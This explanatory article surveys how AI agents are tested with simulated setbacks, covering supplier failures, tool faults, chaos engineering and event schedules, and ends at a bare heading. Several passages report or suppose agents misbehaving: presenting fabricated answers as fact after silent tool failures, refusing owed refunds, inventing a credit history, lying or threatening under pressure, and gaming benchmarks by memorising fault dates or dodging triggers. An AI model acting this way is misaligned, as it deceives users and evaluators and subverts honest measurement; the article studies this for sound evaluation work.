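# Testing how AI agents cope with setbacks in simulated environments

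## What these tests are and where the idea came from

Tests with simulated setbacks examine how an AI system behaves when something goes wrong during a task. A tester gives the system a task in a simulated environment (a shop, a set of booking tools, a house on fire), causes a setback, and records what the system does next. The method comes from software engineering and robotics, and researchers have applied it to language models mostly since 2024.

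In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, for example, a language model runs a vending-machine business for one simulated year, starting with $500. It finds wholesalers on the internet and orders from them by e-mail, and its score is its bank balance at the end of the year. Wholesalers sometimes go out of business. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before it had an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have closed, according to company documentation quoted by the news site Futurism. Testers can then observe how soon the model asks about the missing goods, whether it turns to another wholesaler, and what it tells customers while the machine is empty. Andon Labs attributed GPT-5.1's weaker result mostly to too much trust in its suppliers and surroundings. A single episode can illustrate that explanation but hardly prove it, since the same model might check its supplier in the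 next run.

### The parts of a test

An *agent* is a language model together with the software that lets it act repeatedly through tools, reading each result before choosing the next action. This software is called the *harness*, and it includes the tools, the memory, the prompts and the rules for retrying failed calls. Two agents with the same model but different harnesses can therefore react quite differently to the same broken tool.

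The *environment* is the simulated world, with its state, its rules and the actions it accepts. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, define it as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. At each step the environment is in some state *s*. The agent takes an action *a*, and the environment moves to a new state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*). The agent then receives an observation *o*, which may not reveal the whole state, so it has to choose its next action based on what it has seen and done so far. *Hidden state* consists of facts that affect the outcome but that the agent cannot read directly, such as the supplier's closure, which GPT-5.1 could only infer from e-mails and search results. In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), every action moves the simulated clock forward,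 so making inquiries uses up simulated time.

A *run* is one pass of an agent through an environment, from start to end. A *setback* is an event that the test causes and that makes the agent's goal harder to reach. An agent's own mistake is not a setback, although it may do just as much damage. Engineers who study technical setbacks also distinguish faults from failures. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) defines a fault as the underlying cause, such as a service outage, and a failure as what reaches the agent, such as an error message, a wrong value or no reply.

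To measure the effect of a setback, the tester needs a *control run*, which uses the same task and settings but leaves out the setback. Iannillo and colleagues inject faults through a piece of software placed between the agent and its tools. In their control runs, they leave that software in place but set it to pass everything through unchanged, so it cannot account for a difference in the scores. Comparisons between two agents or two harnesses also need matched conditions. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tests every method on the same tasks, with the same schedule of faults and the same success criteria.

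Chance complicates these tests, because random weather in a simulated shop can give one agent an easier year than another. A *seed* is the number that fixes a simulator's random draws so that the tester can repeat them. Two runs with the same seed are similar but not identical. In the set-up of Iannillo and colleagues, the faults depend on both the seed and the agent's earlier tool calls, so an agent that makes one extra call early on may meet different faults afterwards. The language model's output also varies from run to run.

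### What a tester can observe

After the supplier closes, a tester can check four things. The first is whether the agent notices the setback, for instance by asking why a paid order has not arrived. The second is whether it replans, which here means looking for a new wholesaler instead of writing to the old one again. The third is whether performance recovers, so that the machine fills up and sales return to their earlier level. The fourth is how the agent behaves along the way, since it might improve its bank balance by refusing refunds it owes to customers or inventing a credit history to win over a new wholesaler.

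An agent can succeed at almost any combination of noticing a setback, replanning and recovering. It may notice at once that a wholesaler has closed and do nothing useful about it. It may replan sensibly and still end up poorer because the only remaining wholesaler charges more. Sales may even recover without the agent noticing anything, if it had a full storeroom and a warm month ahead. *When Tools Fail* (2026), a benchmark of recovery from tool errors, supports treating noticing and replanning as separate difficulties. Agents had trouble detecting errors that came without a message. They also struggled with explicit errors that persisted, because after seeing the problem they still had to find another way to reach their goal.

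A final score doesn't distinguish between failing to notice a setback and responding to it badly. If the balance at the end of the year is low, the agent may have missed the closure, or it may have found it on the first day and replanned badly. To improve the agent, a developer would need to know which happened.

### Robustness and recovery

*Robustness* and *recovery* describe different patterns over time, though people often use the words interchangeably. Robustness means performance hardly falls when a setback happens. Recovery means performance falls and then returns. Suppose three agents each run a shop that earns $100 a week, and the main supplier closes. The figures below are invented for illustration.

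| Agent | Week 1 after the closure | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total (control run: $400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $97 | $96 | $98 | $100 | $391 |
| B | $20 | $40 | $75 | $100 | $235 |
| C | $59 | $59 | $59 | $58 | $235 |

Agent A is robust. It keeps 98% of what it would have earned, perhaps because it already bought from two suppliers. Agent B is not robust, since it loses four fifths of its income in the first week, but it recovers fully within the month. Agent C earns as much as B over the four weeks but shows no recovery. Anyone choosing between B and C for another year would choose B, but their equal totals don't show why.

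This matters because the common measures are ratios of totals. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure robustness to faults as the success rate with faults divided by the success rate without them, capped at 1. An agent that completes 80 of 100 tasks normally and 72 under faults scores 0.9. This removes much of the effect of ordinary competence, since a weak agent and a strong one can both score 0.9. But in the shop it would give B and C the same score, 0.59. On short tasks marked pass or fail, recovery also can't be told apart from robustness, because an agent that retries after a tool call times out and then finishes the task counts as a plain success. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and name retries and fallbacks as the way a robust agent copes.

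The terminology is not settled. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) uses "robustness" only for handling reworded tasks and "fault tolerance" for handling tool failures, so two papers that both report on robustness may have measured different things.

### Why ordinary benchmarks leave this out

Most benchmarks for agents measure whether the agent can do a job under good conditions. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a separate study of tool failures, reviews the best-known ones, including WebArena (tasks on websites), OSWorld (tasks on a desktop computer) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software). None of them controls what kind of fault occurs, how long it lasts, or whether the agent can reach the goal another way. If every tool works and only the agent's own actions change anything, a benchmark can't show how an agent reacts to a broken tool. Two agents with the same 90% success rate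 might react in opposite ways.

Agents in ordinary benchmarks do run into trouble, such as a web page that fails to load or a crash in their own code, so a high score probably reflects some ability to recover. But testers don't choose these problems. One agent may meet three of them and another none, and there is no matching run without them, so the tester cannot say how much they affected the final score. A mean success rate also doesn't distinguish an agent that always fails on the same few tasks from one that fails equally often but at random, as Rabanser and colleagues point out.

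### Where the idea came from

Software engineers faced this problem first, and they test for it with *fault injection*, which means deliberately causing an error in a system to see how it responds. They do this because error-handling code seldom runs in normal use, so its defects can stay hidden for a long time. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), a fault-injection study of agents' tool actions, cites some of this earlier work: a 2011 framework for testing how cloud systems recover, a 2015 method called lineage-driven fault injection, and a 2016 survey of software fault injection by Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira. The earlier work and the research on AI agents also share a researcher, since Roberto Natella is one of Iannillo's co-authors on the 2026 study.

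The best-known descendant is Netflix's *chaos engineering*. Its program Chaos Monkey shut down randomly chosen virtual machines that ran the live service, during working hours so that engineers were available to respond. Netflix's blog post on its release dates from July 2012, according to the references of *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (2017). In *Chaos Engineering* (2017), Basiri, Behnam and colleagues turned the practice into an experimental method. They criticised the habit of testing only the "happy path", the course a program takes when no input causes an error, and cited a study that traced 92% of catastrophic system failures to incorrect handling of non-fatal errors.

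Their procedure begins with a measure of normal operation, which at Netflix was the number of video streams that users start each second. In their example, they split a small share of users into two groups. For one group, they make the bookmark service, which stores where a viewer stopped watching, fail. The other group sees no failure. If the system handles the fault well, videos in the first group start from the beginning, and both groups start about as many streams as before. The control run of an agent test serves the same purpose as the second group of viewers.

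Netflix's experiments differ from tests of AI agents in two ways. First, Netflix's engineers had built in responses to failure beforehand, and the experiments checked whether these worked. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019), on the company's later platform for generating such experiments automatically, lists timeouts, retries and fallbacks as responses of this kind. A language-model agent has some of these in its harness, but it must work out much of its response during the run. Second, Basiri and colleagues insisted on experimenting with the live system, arguing that no test copy reproduces it fully. Testers of agents mostly work in simulation, which protects real customers and money but loses the realism of a live system.

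Research on robots instead used disturbances for training. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained controllers for simulated walking, hopping and swimming bodies by trial and reward. They added a second learner, the adversary, which could push the body at chosen points, such as the foot of the one-legged hopper. Whenever the controller received a reward *r*, the adversary received −*r*, so it learned to push in ways that lowered the controller's reward most. The two took turns learning, with one held fixed while the other learned. Averaged across 50 controllers per task, those trained against the adversary earned a higher reward in four tasks than those trained in the ordinary way, even when nothing pushed them in the test. All of these gains were measured in a simulator. The paper also warns that an adversary with unlimited strength can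 always make the task impossible, in which case failure reveals nothing about the controller. This warning applies to any test with setbacks.

In 2024, *HAZARD Challenge* brought language models into a benchmark of simulated disasters. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) noted that the usual simulators for household robots changed only when the robot touched something. They built rooms that catch fire or flood and outdoor scenes in a strong wind, where the agent has to carry valuable objects to safety. The disasters develop according to their own rules. In the fire, each object's temperature drifts towards a weighted average of the temperatures of the room and nearby objects. When an object reaches its ignition point, it starts burning and loses half its value.

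The results are now of historical interest because the models are several generations old. With object labels supplied, an agent using GPT-4 saved 77.8% of the value in the fire, compared with 75.9% for a search algorithm that planned ahead and 53.1% for a simple rule that picked a target at random and fetched it. The gap between GPT-4 and the search algorithm is too small to mean much on 25 test scenes. Wind was far harder. GPT-4 saved 31.1%, the search algorithm 18.0% and the simple rule nothing. In one failure, the model went after a valuable backpack because it was the closest target, but the wind carried it away faster than the agent could follow.

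HAZARD showed that plans suited to a static world fail in one that changes by itself. It was less useful for measuring recovery. The model learned about the fire or wind from its prompts, so it had no surprise to notice. The main comparison was between methods during the disaster, with no calm version of the same scene as a control. A low score in the wind could mean that the decisions were bad or that most of the objects could not be saved. *Alpha* (2026), a later test of simulated robot arms directed by language models, addresses that ambiguity by putting a scripted controller through the same disturbances. If the scripted controller also fails, the setback may have been too severe for any competent agent.

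## Building a world in which a setback matters

Running a scripted controller through the same disturbances, as *Alpha* does, can show afterwards that a setback was too severe. Designers can also avoid the problem from the start by building an environment in which a setback has consequences and a competent agent can do something about them. An invented shop, small enough to check by hand, illustrates how to do this.

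### A simulated shop

The shop runs for 100 days and starts with 1,000 in cash. Each day it pays 50 in costs and sells goods for 80, so it gains 30 a day and ends with 4,000 if nothing goes wrong. Its supplier fails with probability 0.02 each day. When it fails, deliveries stop for five days, and the shop has nothing to sell but still pays its costs.

Two simple agents respond differently. A passive agent waits for the supplier to come back and loses five days of sales, worth 400. The other pays a backup supplier 60 on the day of the failure. The backup delivers from the next day, so this agent loses 140, made up of one day of sales and the fee. After a single failure halfway through, the passive agent ends with 3,600 and the other with 3,860. Both shops look healthy despite the difference of 260, so someone who saw only the final balances might call both agents robust.

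### What the environment needs

A setback has consequences for the agent only if the environment contains a resource that can run out. This is cash in the shop, and usually the number of actions in tests of broken tools. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026), a benchmark of faulty tool calls, limits the steps, calls and retries for each task, and testers can tighten these limits to increase the stress without changing the task. Without any limit, an agent can appear to recover just by repeating the same call. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, temporary faults such as timeouts clear with probability 0.5 at each retry. An agent that repeated the call up to ten times would get past all but about one in 1,000 of these faults, and the tester would learn nothing about its planning.

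Delays between an action and its effect force the agent to decide before it has seen the full damage. The backup supplier takes a day to deliver, so some sales are already lost when the agent reacts. If goods arrived at once, the agent could ignore every risk until the shelves were empty and then fix the problem in one step, so the test would measure reaction but not foresight. Business simulations use much longer delays. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a simulated year of online trading, describes an order of 40 units that costs 2,447 yuan on the day the agent places it and brings in its first cash on day 16. An agent that spends everything on such orders may have nothing left for a setback in between, even if every order is profitable. But long delays can also mislead the tester, because a good decision late in the run may bring in money only after the run has ended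 and so appear as a loss in the final balance.

Hiding part of the environment's state makes the agent work out what has gone wrong. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a software start-up and hides how satisfied customers are and how much they would pay. The agent sees only what a real manager could see, such as cancellations, support tickets and complaints on simulated social media. If a screen displayed the cause of the cancellations, the test would no longer measure whether the agent can diagnose the problem. In the shop, a message that the supplier will return in exactly five days would be a similar shortcut, because the agent would only have to compare 400 with 140. Without the message, it has to decide whether to pay 60 for cover against an outage that might end tomorrow.

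Hidden facts need warning signs, though, because without any evidence a good response is a guess, and the tester can't distinguish a careful agent from a lucky one. For example, the shop's supplier might deliver late on the two days before it fails. Designers can make a setback harder to notice by making its warning signs less obvious. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, some faults block access and produce an error message, while others return part of the data as if it were complete. A setback without an error message is called a *silent failure*. Agents presented a wrong answer as fact in 38.3% of the runs with partial data, compared with 15.3% of the runs where the system denied permission to read a file. The missing error message probably explains much of this gap, though partial data also gives the agent more material for a plausible wrong answer.

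There must also be at least one alternative route to the goal. Without one, the right response is to stop and report the problem, and the tester can't distinguish good replanning from bad because every agent fails. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) contains 830 database questions that an agent can answer through either of two sequences of function calls that share no functions. The environment disables the first function the agent tries for its solution, so the setback affects whichever route the agent prefers. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* instead attaches the fault to one particular tool, which is less dependable. In 118 of its 2,100 runs, the fault never occurred because the agent didn't make the call that triggers it. The alternative route should also have a drawback. If using the backup supplier had none, the agent could switch at every hint of trouble without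 using judgement.

Finally, the environment needs a *point of no return*, a state from which a run cannot recover, which is usually bankruptcy. The start-up in *CEO-BENCH* goes bankrupt as soon as its cash falls below zero, and the merchant in *E-Commerce Bench* goes bankrupt after ten consecutive days with a negative bank balance. Without such a state, an agent can make up for almost any mistake if the run is long enough, so acting late costs money but never decides the outcome. The shop with 1,000 in cash comes close to having no such state, because five days of costs are only 250 and a single failure can't ruin it. The drawback of bankruptcy is that a run that ends on day 3 provides no information about the other 97 days.

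### The same setback on different days

Now restart the shop with 100 in cash and leave everything else unchanged. It goes bankrupt if its cash is below zero at the end of a day. If the first failure comes on day *d*, the shop has 100 + 30(*d* − 1) that morning. The passive agent then pays 250 in costs over five days without any income. It goes bankrupt if

100 + 30(*d* − 1) < 250,

which holds for days 1 to 5. After a failure on day 6 it is left with exactly zero and survives. The probability of a first failure on days 1 to 5 is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. The agent that buys the backup pays 50 in costs and 60 for the fee on the day of the failure. Only a failure on day 1 ruins it, with a probability of 2%. Both figures cover only the first failure, and a second one soon afterwards could still ruin the passive agent.

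| Day of the first failure | Passive agent | Agent that buys the backup | What the failure tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bankrupt | Bankrupt | Nothing about the response |
| 2–5 | Bankrupt | Survives, loses 140 | Whether the agent acts in time to survive |
| 6–99 | Survives, loses 160 to 400 | Survives, loses 140 | How much money the response saves |
| 100 | Survives, loses 80 | Survives, loses 140 | Whether the agent sees that the backup is no longer worth buying |

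The setback is the same in every row, but what it tests depends on when it happens. On day 100, the agent that replans pays 60 for goods that would arrive after the shop has closed, so a tester who gave credit for any replanning would reward the worse decision. If the tester recorded only that each run had one supplier failure, the results would average over cases that have little in common.

The low-cash shop also shows that an agent can lose its last chance to save the shop well before the shop goes bankrupt. Suppose the supplier fails on day 5, when the shop opens with 220. If the agent only waits, its cash falls below zero on day 9. But day 7 is the last day the backup can save the shop, because three days of costs and the fee would leave it with 10. On day 8, paying the fee would push the balance to −40. An agent that has done nothing by the evening of day 7 can therefore no longer save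 the shop, even though it still has 70 in the bank, so a tester who looks for the decisive mistake on the day of the bankruptcy will miss it.

### Keeping the task solvable

Neither agent can survive a failure on day 1, whatever it does in the shop. Counting this as poor recovery would blame the agent for a defect in the environment. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on the design of agent benchmarks, describes this danger for invalid tasks in general. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) states that a task should be solvable *if and only if* the agent has the skill the task is meant to measure.

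The "only if" is easy to overlook. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and did better than an agent based on GPT-4o. Some of the requests are impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counted an empty response to those as a success. The shop with 1,000 in cash would have the same weakness if the tester checked only whether it survived, because the passive agent would nearly always pass.

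The simplest way to keep a task solvable is to build two separate routes and block only one, as Wang and colleagues do. In larger environments, a program can check that a route remains open. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 327 retail tasks with 1,665 tools, uses a program to list the sequences of tool calls that lead from the customer's request to the answer. It then blocks tools only in ways that leave at least one sequence intact. Where nobody can list all the routes, Zhu and colleagues recommend writing an automatic solver that completes the task. This proves that a solution exists, but if the solver can read hidden state, an agent may not be able to find that solution from the evidence it has.

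Another method comes from research on training. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, used mazes to address Pinto and colleagues' warning about overly strong adversaries. A program that places walls so as to make a learning agent fail has an easy way to do it, which is to wall off the goal. They therefore added a second agent and rewarded the program for the difference between the two scores:

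regret = score of the second agent − score of the first agent.

In an impossible maze both agents fail and the difference between them, the regret, is zero, so the program gains nothing from building one. It gains most from mazes that the second agent solves and the first doesn't. Suppose the first agent in the low-cash shop is the passive one, the second is the one that buys the backup, and a bankrupt shop counts as zero. A single failure then gives a regret of 0 on day 1, 2,960 on days 2 to 5 and 260 on most later days. High regret marks the days when the response decides whether the shop survives. But if the second agent is too weak, a hard but solvable environment looks impossible.

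Guaranteeing that tasks can be solved also doesn't make them equally hard. In *PlanBench-XL*, GPT-5.4 succeeded in about 30% of tasks under the standard blocking, but in just over 10% when only the longest route was left. Wang and colleagues found that the length of the backup plan made no difference. But their questions take at most three steps, while those of Liu and colleagues take at least five tool calls, so length may matter only in longer tasks.

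With random faults, chance also decides whether a task stays solvable in the way the agent expects. An agent that retries everything looks skilful if the fault happens to clear, and a more thoughtful agent may look poor if it doesn't. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets the situation for each run in advance. In some runs the original tool remains usable and retrying can work. In others it stays blocked, and the agent has to switch to an equivalent tool. In the rest every useful tool is blocked, and the agent should stop and pass the problem on. Random faults still occur, but never more than two in a row on the same tool, so bad luck can't turn a run that calls for retrying into one that calls for switching.

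Real setbacks sometimes leave no way out, but a test that guarantees another route favours agents that never give up. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a separate condition in which the agent had only irrelevant functions. Llama 3.3 gave up fairly readily before using its whole budget, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying. Both models are now old, but the contrast is instructive because they had scored almost the same without setbacks (64.0% and 64.1%).

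Impossible tasks are awkward to score. Chen and colleagues use them only for training, because the benchmarks they build on give no credit for stopping correctly. They also avoid adding a reward for stopping, since it could lead agents to quit too early. It therefore seems best to make every task in the main test solvable and to score impossible tasks separately, without telling the agent which kind it faces.

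### Characters run by rules and characters played by a model

In the simulated shop, the backup supplier charges 60 no matter what the agent writes to it. A designer could instead have a language model answer the agent's messages as the supplier, as in *Vending-Bench*. Andrzejewski, who tested an agent in the video game Minecraft, wants a simulation to be replicable and realistic, among other things, but these two aims conflict when the simulation includes people.

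The main argument for fixed rules is control. The same offer gets the same answer in every run, and a tester can look up why a supplier refused. A supplier played by a model may change its prices from one run to the next. It is also "persuadable", as Fan and colleagues put it, so an eloquent agent can talk it into selling below its minimum price. *CEO-BENCH* makes a similar criticism of *Vending-Bench*, whose suppliers can reward promises that no real business would believe. Both papers are criticising a competitor, but the problem is serious for tests with setbacks. If an agent can talk its way out of a shortage, its good result shows that it can persuade a language model and is little evidence of how it would handle a real shortage.

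*Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. Success rates differed by nearly 9 percentage points between two versions of Claude Sonnet in that role. If two testers used different models for their customers, a difference this large could easily hide or imitate the effect of a setback. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), agents succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers but in up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers volunteered all the relevant information at the start, tolerated the agent's errors and never became really frustrated. Such a customer would make a setback less severe, for instance by accepting a late order that a real customer would have cancelled.

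One reason to have a model play the characters is that rules cover only the responses their designers thought of. After a supplier failure, a resourceful agent might propose a smaller delivery, ask to pay later or request an introduction to another wholesaler. A rule-driven supplier can't agree to any of this unless someone has programmed it to, so the environment would record a creative recovery as a failed one. Free conversation also matters if the tester wants to see whether the agent lies or makes threats under pressure, because the agent has little reason to do either with a supplier that responds only to prices.

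Fan and colleagues combine the two approaches. A fixed program decides each supplier's prices, concessions and acceptances, and a language model only puts these decisions into words. The environment rejects a deal if the price in the conversation doesn't match the program's price, so a model error can't create a bargain. Variation in the wording can still affect whether an agent detects fraud, because about a quarter of the suppliers are fraudulent and much of the evidence lies in what they write. The design also limits how an agent can respond to a setback. The agent must pay for every order in full as soon as a deal closes, so it can't arrange to pay later when it is short of cash, although a real merchant might try that first.

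*COMPASS* (2025) gives more freedom to the language model that plays the user. The designers fix the mix of user types in advance, using four independent dimensions that produce 108 possible types, but leave the exact replies to the model. For example, 80% of the users accept the agent's recommendation and 20% ask it to check its solution. These percentages are the designers' assumptions, and an agent that does well with mostly trusting users may do worse with a more suspicious public.

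Fixed rules are the better choice for testing whether an agent can keep a business solvent after a supplier fails, because the result depends on prices and dates that the tester has to hold constant. It is hard to test how an agent treats people when money is short without having a model play a character. The tester then needs to repeat the test and, as *Lost in Simulation* recommends, use more than one model in the role.

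## Choosing, timing and randomising the misfortunes

Once the environment works, the designer has to decide which setbacks will occur, when, and how severe they will be. An *event schedule* records these decisions for one run. Depending on the schedule, the same simulated shop can test foresight or little more than patience.

### Kinds of setback

Engineers usually sort faults by technical cause. Gupta, for instance, groups them into network faults, rate limits and data faults, and also records whether a retry can succeed, which is often more useful to know than the cause. A service that briefly refuses further requests and one that suspends the agent's account both count as rate limits, but the agent can wait out a brief refusal, while after a suspension it has to look elsewhere.

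It therefore makes more sense for a test of recovery to sort setbacks by how they affect the agent's options. Most of the setbacks testers have tried fall into six kinds.

| What the setback does | Example in the shop | What a good response involves |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a resource | A thief takes 300 in cash | Cutting back to what is left |
| Blocks a route | The supplier stops delivering | Finding another supplier |
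| Delays an effect | Goods arrive four days late | Bridging the gap, or simply waiting |
| Gives false information | The stock list shows goods that aren't there | Checking against a second source |
| Changes a rule | The supplier now accepts only large orders | Dropping a habit that used to work |
| Makes a partner default | The supplier takes the money and sends nothing | Limiting the loss and deciding whom to trust |

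One event can combine several kinds of misfortune. A supplier that closes after taking a payment both defaults and blocks a route, and an agent may deal with one problem and forget the other. Testing each kind separately makes a failure easier to diagnose. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of how agents detect and recover from tool faults, isolates false information in this way. Its corrupted tool calls change only the value the agent receives and leave the environment in the state a successful call would have produced. If the agent then goes wrong, the tester can attribute the failure to the false value rather than to a damaged database.

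Rule changes are easy to overlook because nothing appears to break. *CEO-BENCH*, by Chen and colleagues, simulates a start-up whose competitor from time to time raises the quality that customers expect. The agent's product is as good as before, but more customers cancel. An agent that has found a profitable price may keep charging it long after it no longer makes money.

The designer also has to choose how often each kind occurs. Iannillo and colleagues based their mix on real incidents collected from 57,240 discussion threads in 1,774 open-source projects for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. This is much better than guessing, but developers probably report persistent faults more often than timeouts that clear by themselves, so the mix may contain too few brief faults.

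### Severity, duration, visibility and clustering

A tester can raise the *severity* of a setback in steps to find the point where the agent stops coping. The documentation of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, suggests corrupting between 0% and 100% of the values in a tool's response. It treats a gradual decline in the score as a sign of a resilient agent and a sudden drop as a sign of a fragile one. This interpretation can mislead, because many users would prefer an agent that copes perfectly until half the values are wrong and then fails completely over one that gets a little worse with every wrong value.

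The right response to a fault depends on its *duration*. Iannillo and colleagues distinguish permanent, transient and intermittent faults. Retrying is useless against a permanent fault and usually enough for a transient one. An intermittent fault is harder to judge, because it appears to be over after every successful retry. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, each fault occurs once and later calls work normally. The study can therefore show whether agents notice a fault and try again, but it provides little evidence about whether they can replan.

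*Visibility* ranges from a clear error message to a silent failure. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* tests silent failures separately, by replacing a correct tool output with a well-formed, plausible but wrong one. This is sensible because a harness that retries after every error message could score very well on visible faults and have no defence against silent ones.

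*Clustering* can change the outcome even when the number of outages stays the same, because reserves take time to rebuild. Suppose the passive agent, which waits out every outage, has 400 in cash when the supplier fails. Five days of costs without sales leave it with 150. If the supplier fails again immediately, the shop is bankrupt four days later. With four ordinary days between the outages, the shop earns another 120, and the total of 270 is enough to survive the second outage.

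Several tools can also fail at the same time. Strands Agents recommends testing each tool's failure alone first, so that the tester can tell which one caused the problem when a combined test goes badly. This works unless one tool is the backup for another, in which case each failure is harmless by itself and the problem appears only when both tools fail.

### When the setback strikes

The simplest schedule gives every setback a fixed date, as in the year-long calendar of promotions, disasters and supply shocks that Fan and colleagues use. All agents face the same event on the same day, which makes their runs easy to compare. But with fixed dates, researchers can't tell skill from memory. Suppose the shop's supplier always fails on day 50. An agent that knows the date pays for the backup on day 49, loses no sales and ends with 3,940. One that reacts on the day ends with 3,860. The first agent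 scores higher, but it might be helpless if the failure came on any other day.

An agent can learn the dates of misfortunes without anyone intending it. The model's training data may include the benchmark's code or accounts of earlier runs, and developers who adjust their prompts after each attempt end up fitting them to the schedule. A random schedule has the same weakness if the seed never changes, and Chen and colleagues ran every model on seed 42. A tester can check for memorisation by moving the dates. In the shop, a failure on day 60 does the same damage as one on day 50, so an agent that repeatedly does worse when the failure moves from day 50 to day 60 has probably learned the original date.

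Another method is to trigger the setback after a number of actions that the agent doesn't know. This suits short tasks, where the tester wants the setback to arrive once the work is under way. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* injects the fault at the first suitable call once the step number reaches half the number of user turns in the task. Timeouts and corrupted answers occurred at a median of step 2. Missing tools and renamed arguments required a call to one particular tool, so they occurred later, at a median of step 5. If agents cope worse with a missing tool than with a timeout, the reason may be the kind of fault or its later timing.

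The two faults that were triggered by the use of a particular tool occurred in only 71% and 74% of their trials. Counting trials without a fault can make an agent seem considerably better at recovering than it is. If a fault occurs in 71% of trials, an agent that recovers from half of the faults and completes every fault-free trial has an overall success rate of 64.5%.

In a long simulation, a setback scheduled by turn count can reach agents at different simulated dates, even when they should face the same conditions. Fan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 completed the simulated year in 432 turns and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2,628. If both spread their turns evenly, a setback on turn 400 would hit Claude in early December and Gemini in late February. Claude would have less than a month to recover, while Gemini would have about ten months.

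### A fixed chance at every step

Many tests of broken tools draw a random number at each call. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this in planning tasks, such as completing a course timetable. The agent has to fill each empty slot with a course that fits it, while keeping the whole timetable within limits on things like credits and price. The designers can make a task longer by adding empty slots, and harder by adding decoys, which are courses that fit their slot but break a limit on the whole timetable.

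To simulate unreliable tools, Yang and colleagues rejected calls at random with probability 0.1 or 0.3. They tested one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, only on the timetables. Even the lower rate noticeably reduced its scores at every length and difficulty. The higher rate reduced them further, and scores fell most on tasks with more empty slots and more decoys.

The probabilities help to interpret this. A task of 20 calls escapes without any rejection with probability

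0.9²⁰ = 12% at the lower rate, and 0.7²⁰ = 0.08% at the higher rate.

But this model averaged 156 steps per task across the whole benchmark when nothing was failing. If each step is one call, it would meet about 16 rejections per task at the lower rate and 47 at the higher one, and almost every task would have some. Rejections this frequent are a constant condition of the environment, with no period before or after the setback, so the test measures how well the model works with unreliable tools and shows very little about how it recovers.

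Longer tasks may also have been affected more simply because they contain more calls that can be rejected. For half of all runs to escape rejection, a tester would need a rejection rate of about 3.4% for tasks of 20 calls, but only 0.44% for tasks of 156 calls. The timetable domain has only one task for each of its 54 combinations of length and difficulty, so differences between individual combinations could easily be due to chance.

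A fixed chance of failure per call also penalises careful agents, because they make more calls. An agent that checks each of its 20 calls with a second one gets four rejections on average at the lower rate, while an agent that doesn't check gets two. Some benchmarks vary the rate between tools. Gaia2, for example, gives each tool its own random failure probability, according to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026). An agent could then, in principle, learn which tools to avoid, which it couldn't do if they all failed equally often.

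The shop draws once per simulated day, so extra calls don't bring extra failures. With a daily probability of 0.02, a run contains two failures on average, but

0.98¹⁰⁰ = 13%

of runs contain none at all. These runs reveal nothing about recovery, however well the agent does in them. At the other extreme, if the simulator makes a draw on every day, including days when the supplier is already down, about 5% of runs contain five failures or more. Someone who tests an agent on eight random runs should expect one without any failure, and perhaps one that is much harder than the rest.

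### Poisson processes and triggers

A *Poisson process* extends the daily draw to continuous time. Events occur at an average rate λ, and the probability of exactly *k* events in a period of length *t* is

P(*k*) = e^(−λ*t*) (λ*t*)^*k* / *k*!

With λ = 0.02 per day and *t* = 100 days, the probability of no failure is e⁻², or 13.5%, almost the same as with daily draws. The Poisson process is useful when actions take varying amounts of simulated time, because the risk depends only on elapsed time. In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen and colleagues use a Poisson distribution for the number of new customers each day, and yes-or-no draws for shocks such as involuntary cancellations.

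Daily draws and Poisson processes are memoryless, so after a failure in the shop, the probability of another in the following ten days is 18%, the same as in any other ten days. Such schedules can show whether an agent keeps a reserve against trouble it can't predict, but not whether it reads warning signs, unless the designer adds some. They also produce clusters only by chance, whereas real outages often share a cause, such as a storm that closes several roads. A designer can imitate this by letting the failure rate switch between a low level and a high one.

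Setbacks can also depend on the agent's state. In *CEO-BENCH*, the probability of an outage falls as the agent spends more on operations, down to a fixed minimum. The test can therefore reward prevention, which would be impossible if an outage came on day 50 whatever the agent did. The competitor follows a preset sequence of moves but also reacts to the agent. If the agent has improved its product by *I* in total, the competitor raises customers' expectations by *u* × *I*, where *u* is a random number between 0.2 and 0.5. On average, this offsets 35% of the agent's gain.

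Triggers of this kind can distort comparisons, because an agent that improves its product twice as much faces twice the rise in expectations. A tester who measured only the loss after the competitor's move might conclude that the stronger agent was more fragile. An agent can also learn to avoid a trigger. For instance, if the supplier failed whenever the shop's cash passed 2,000, an agent might do best by staying just below that sum, which is unrelated to handling a failure.

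### Separate random numbers for events

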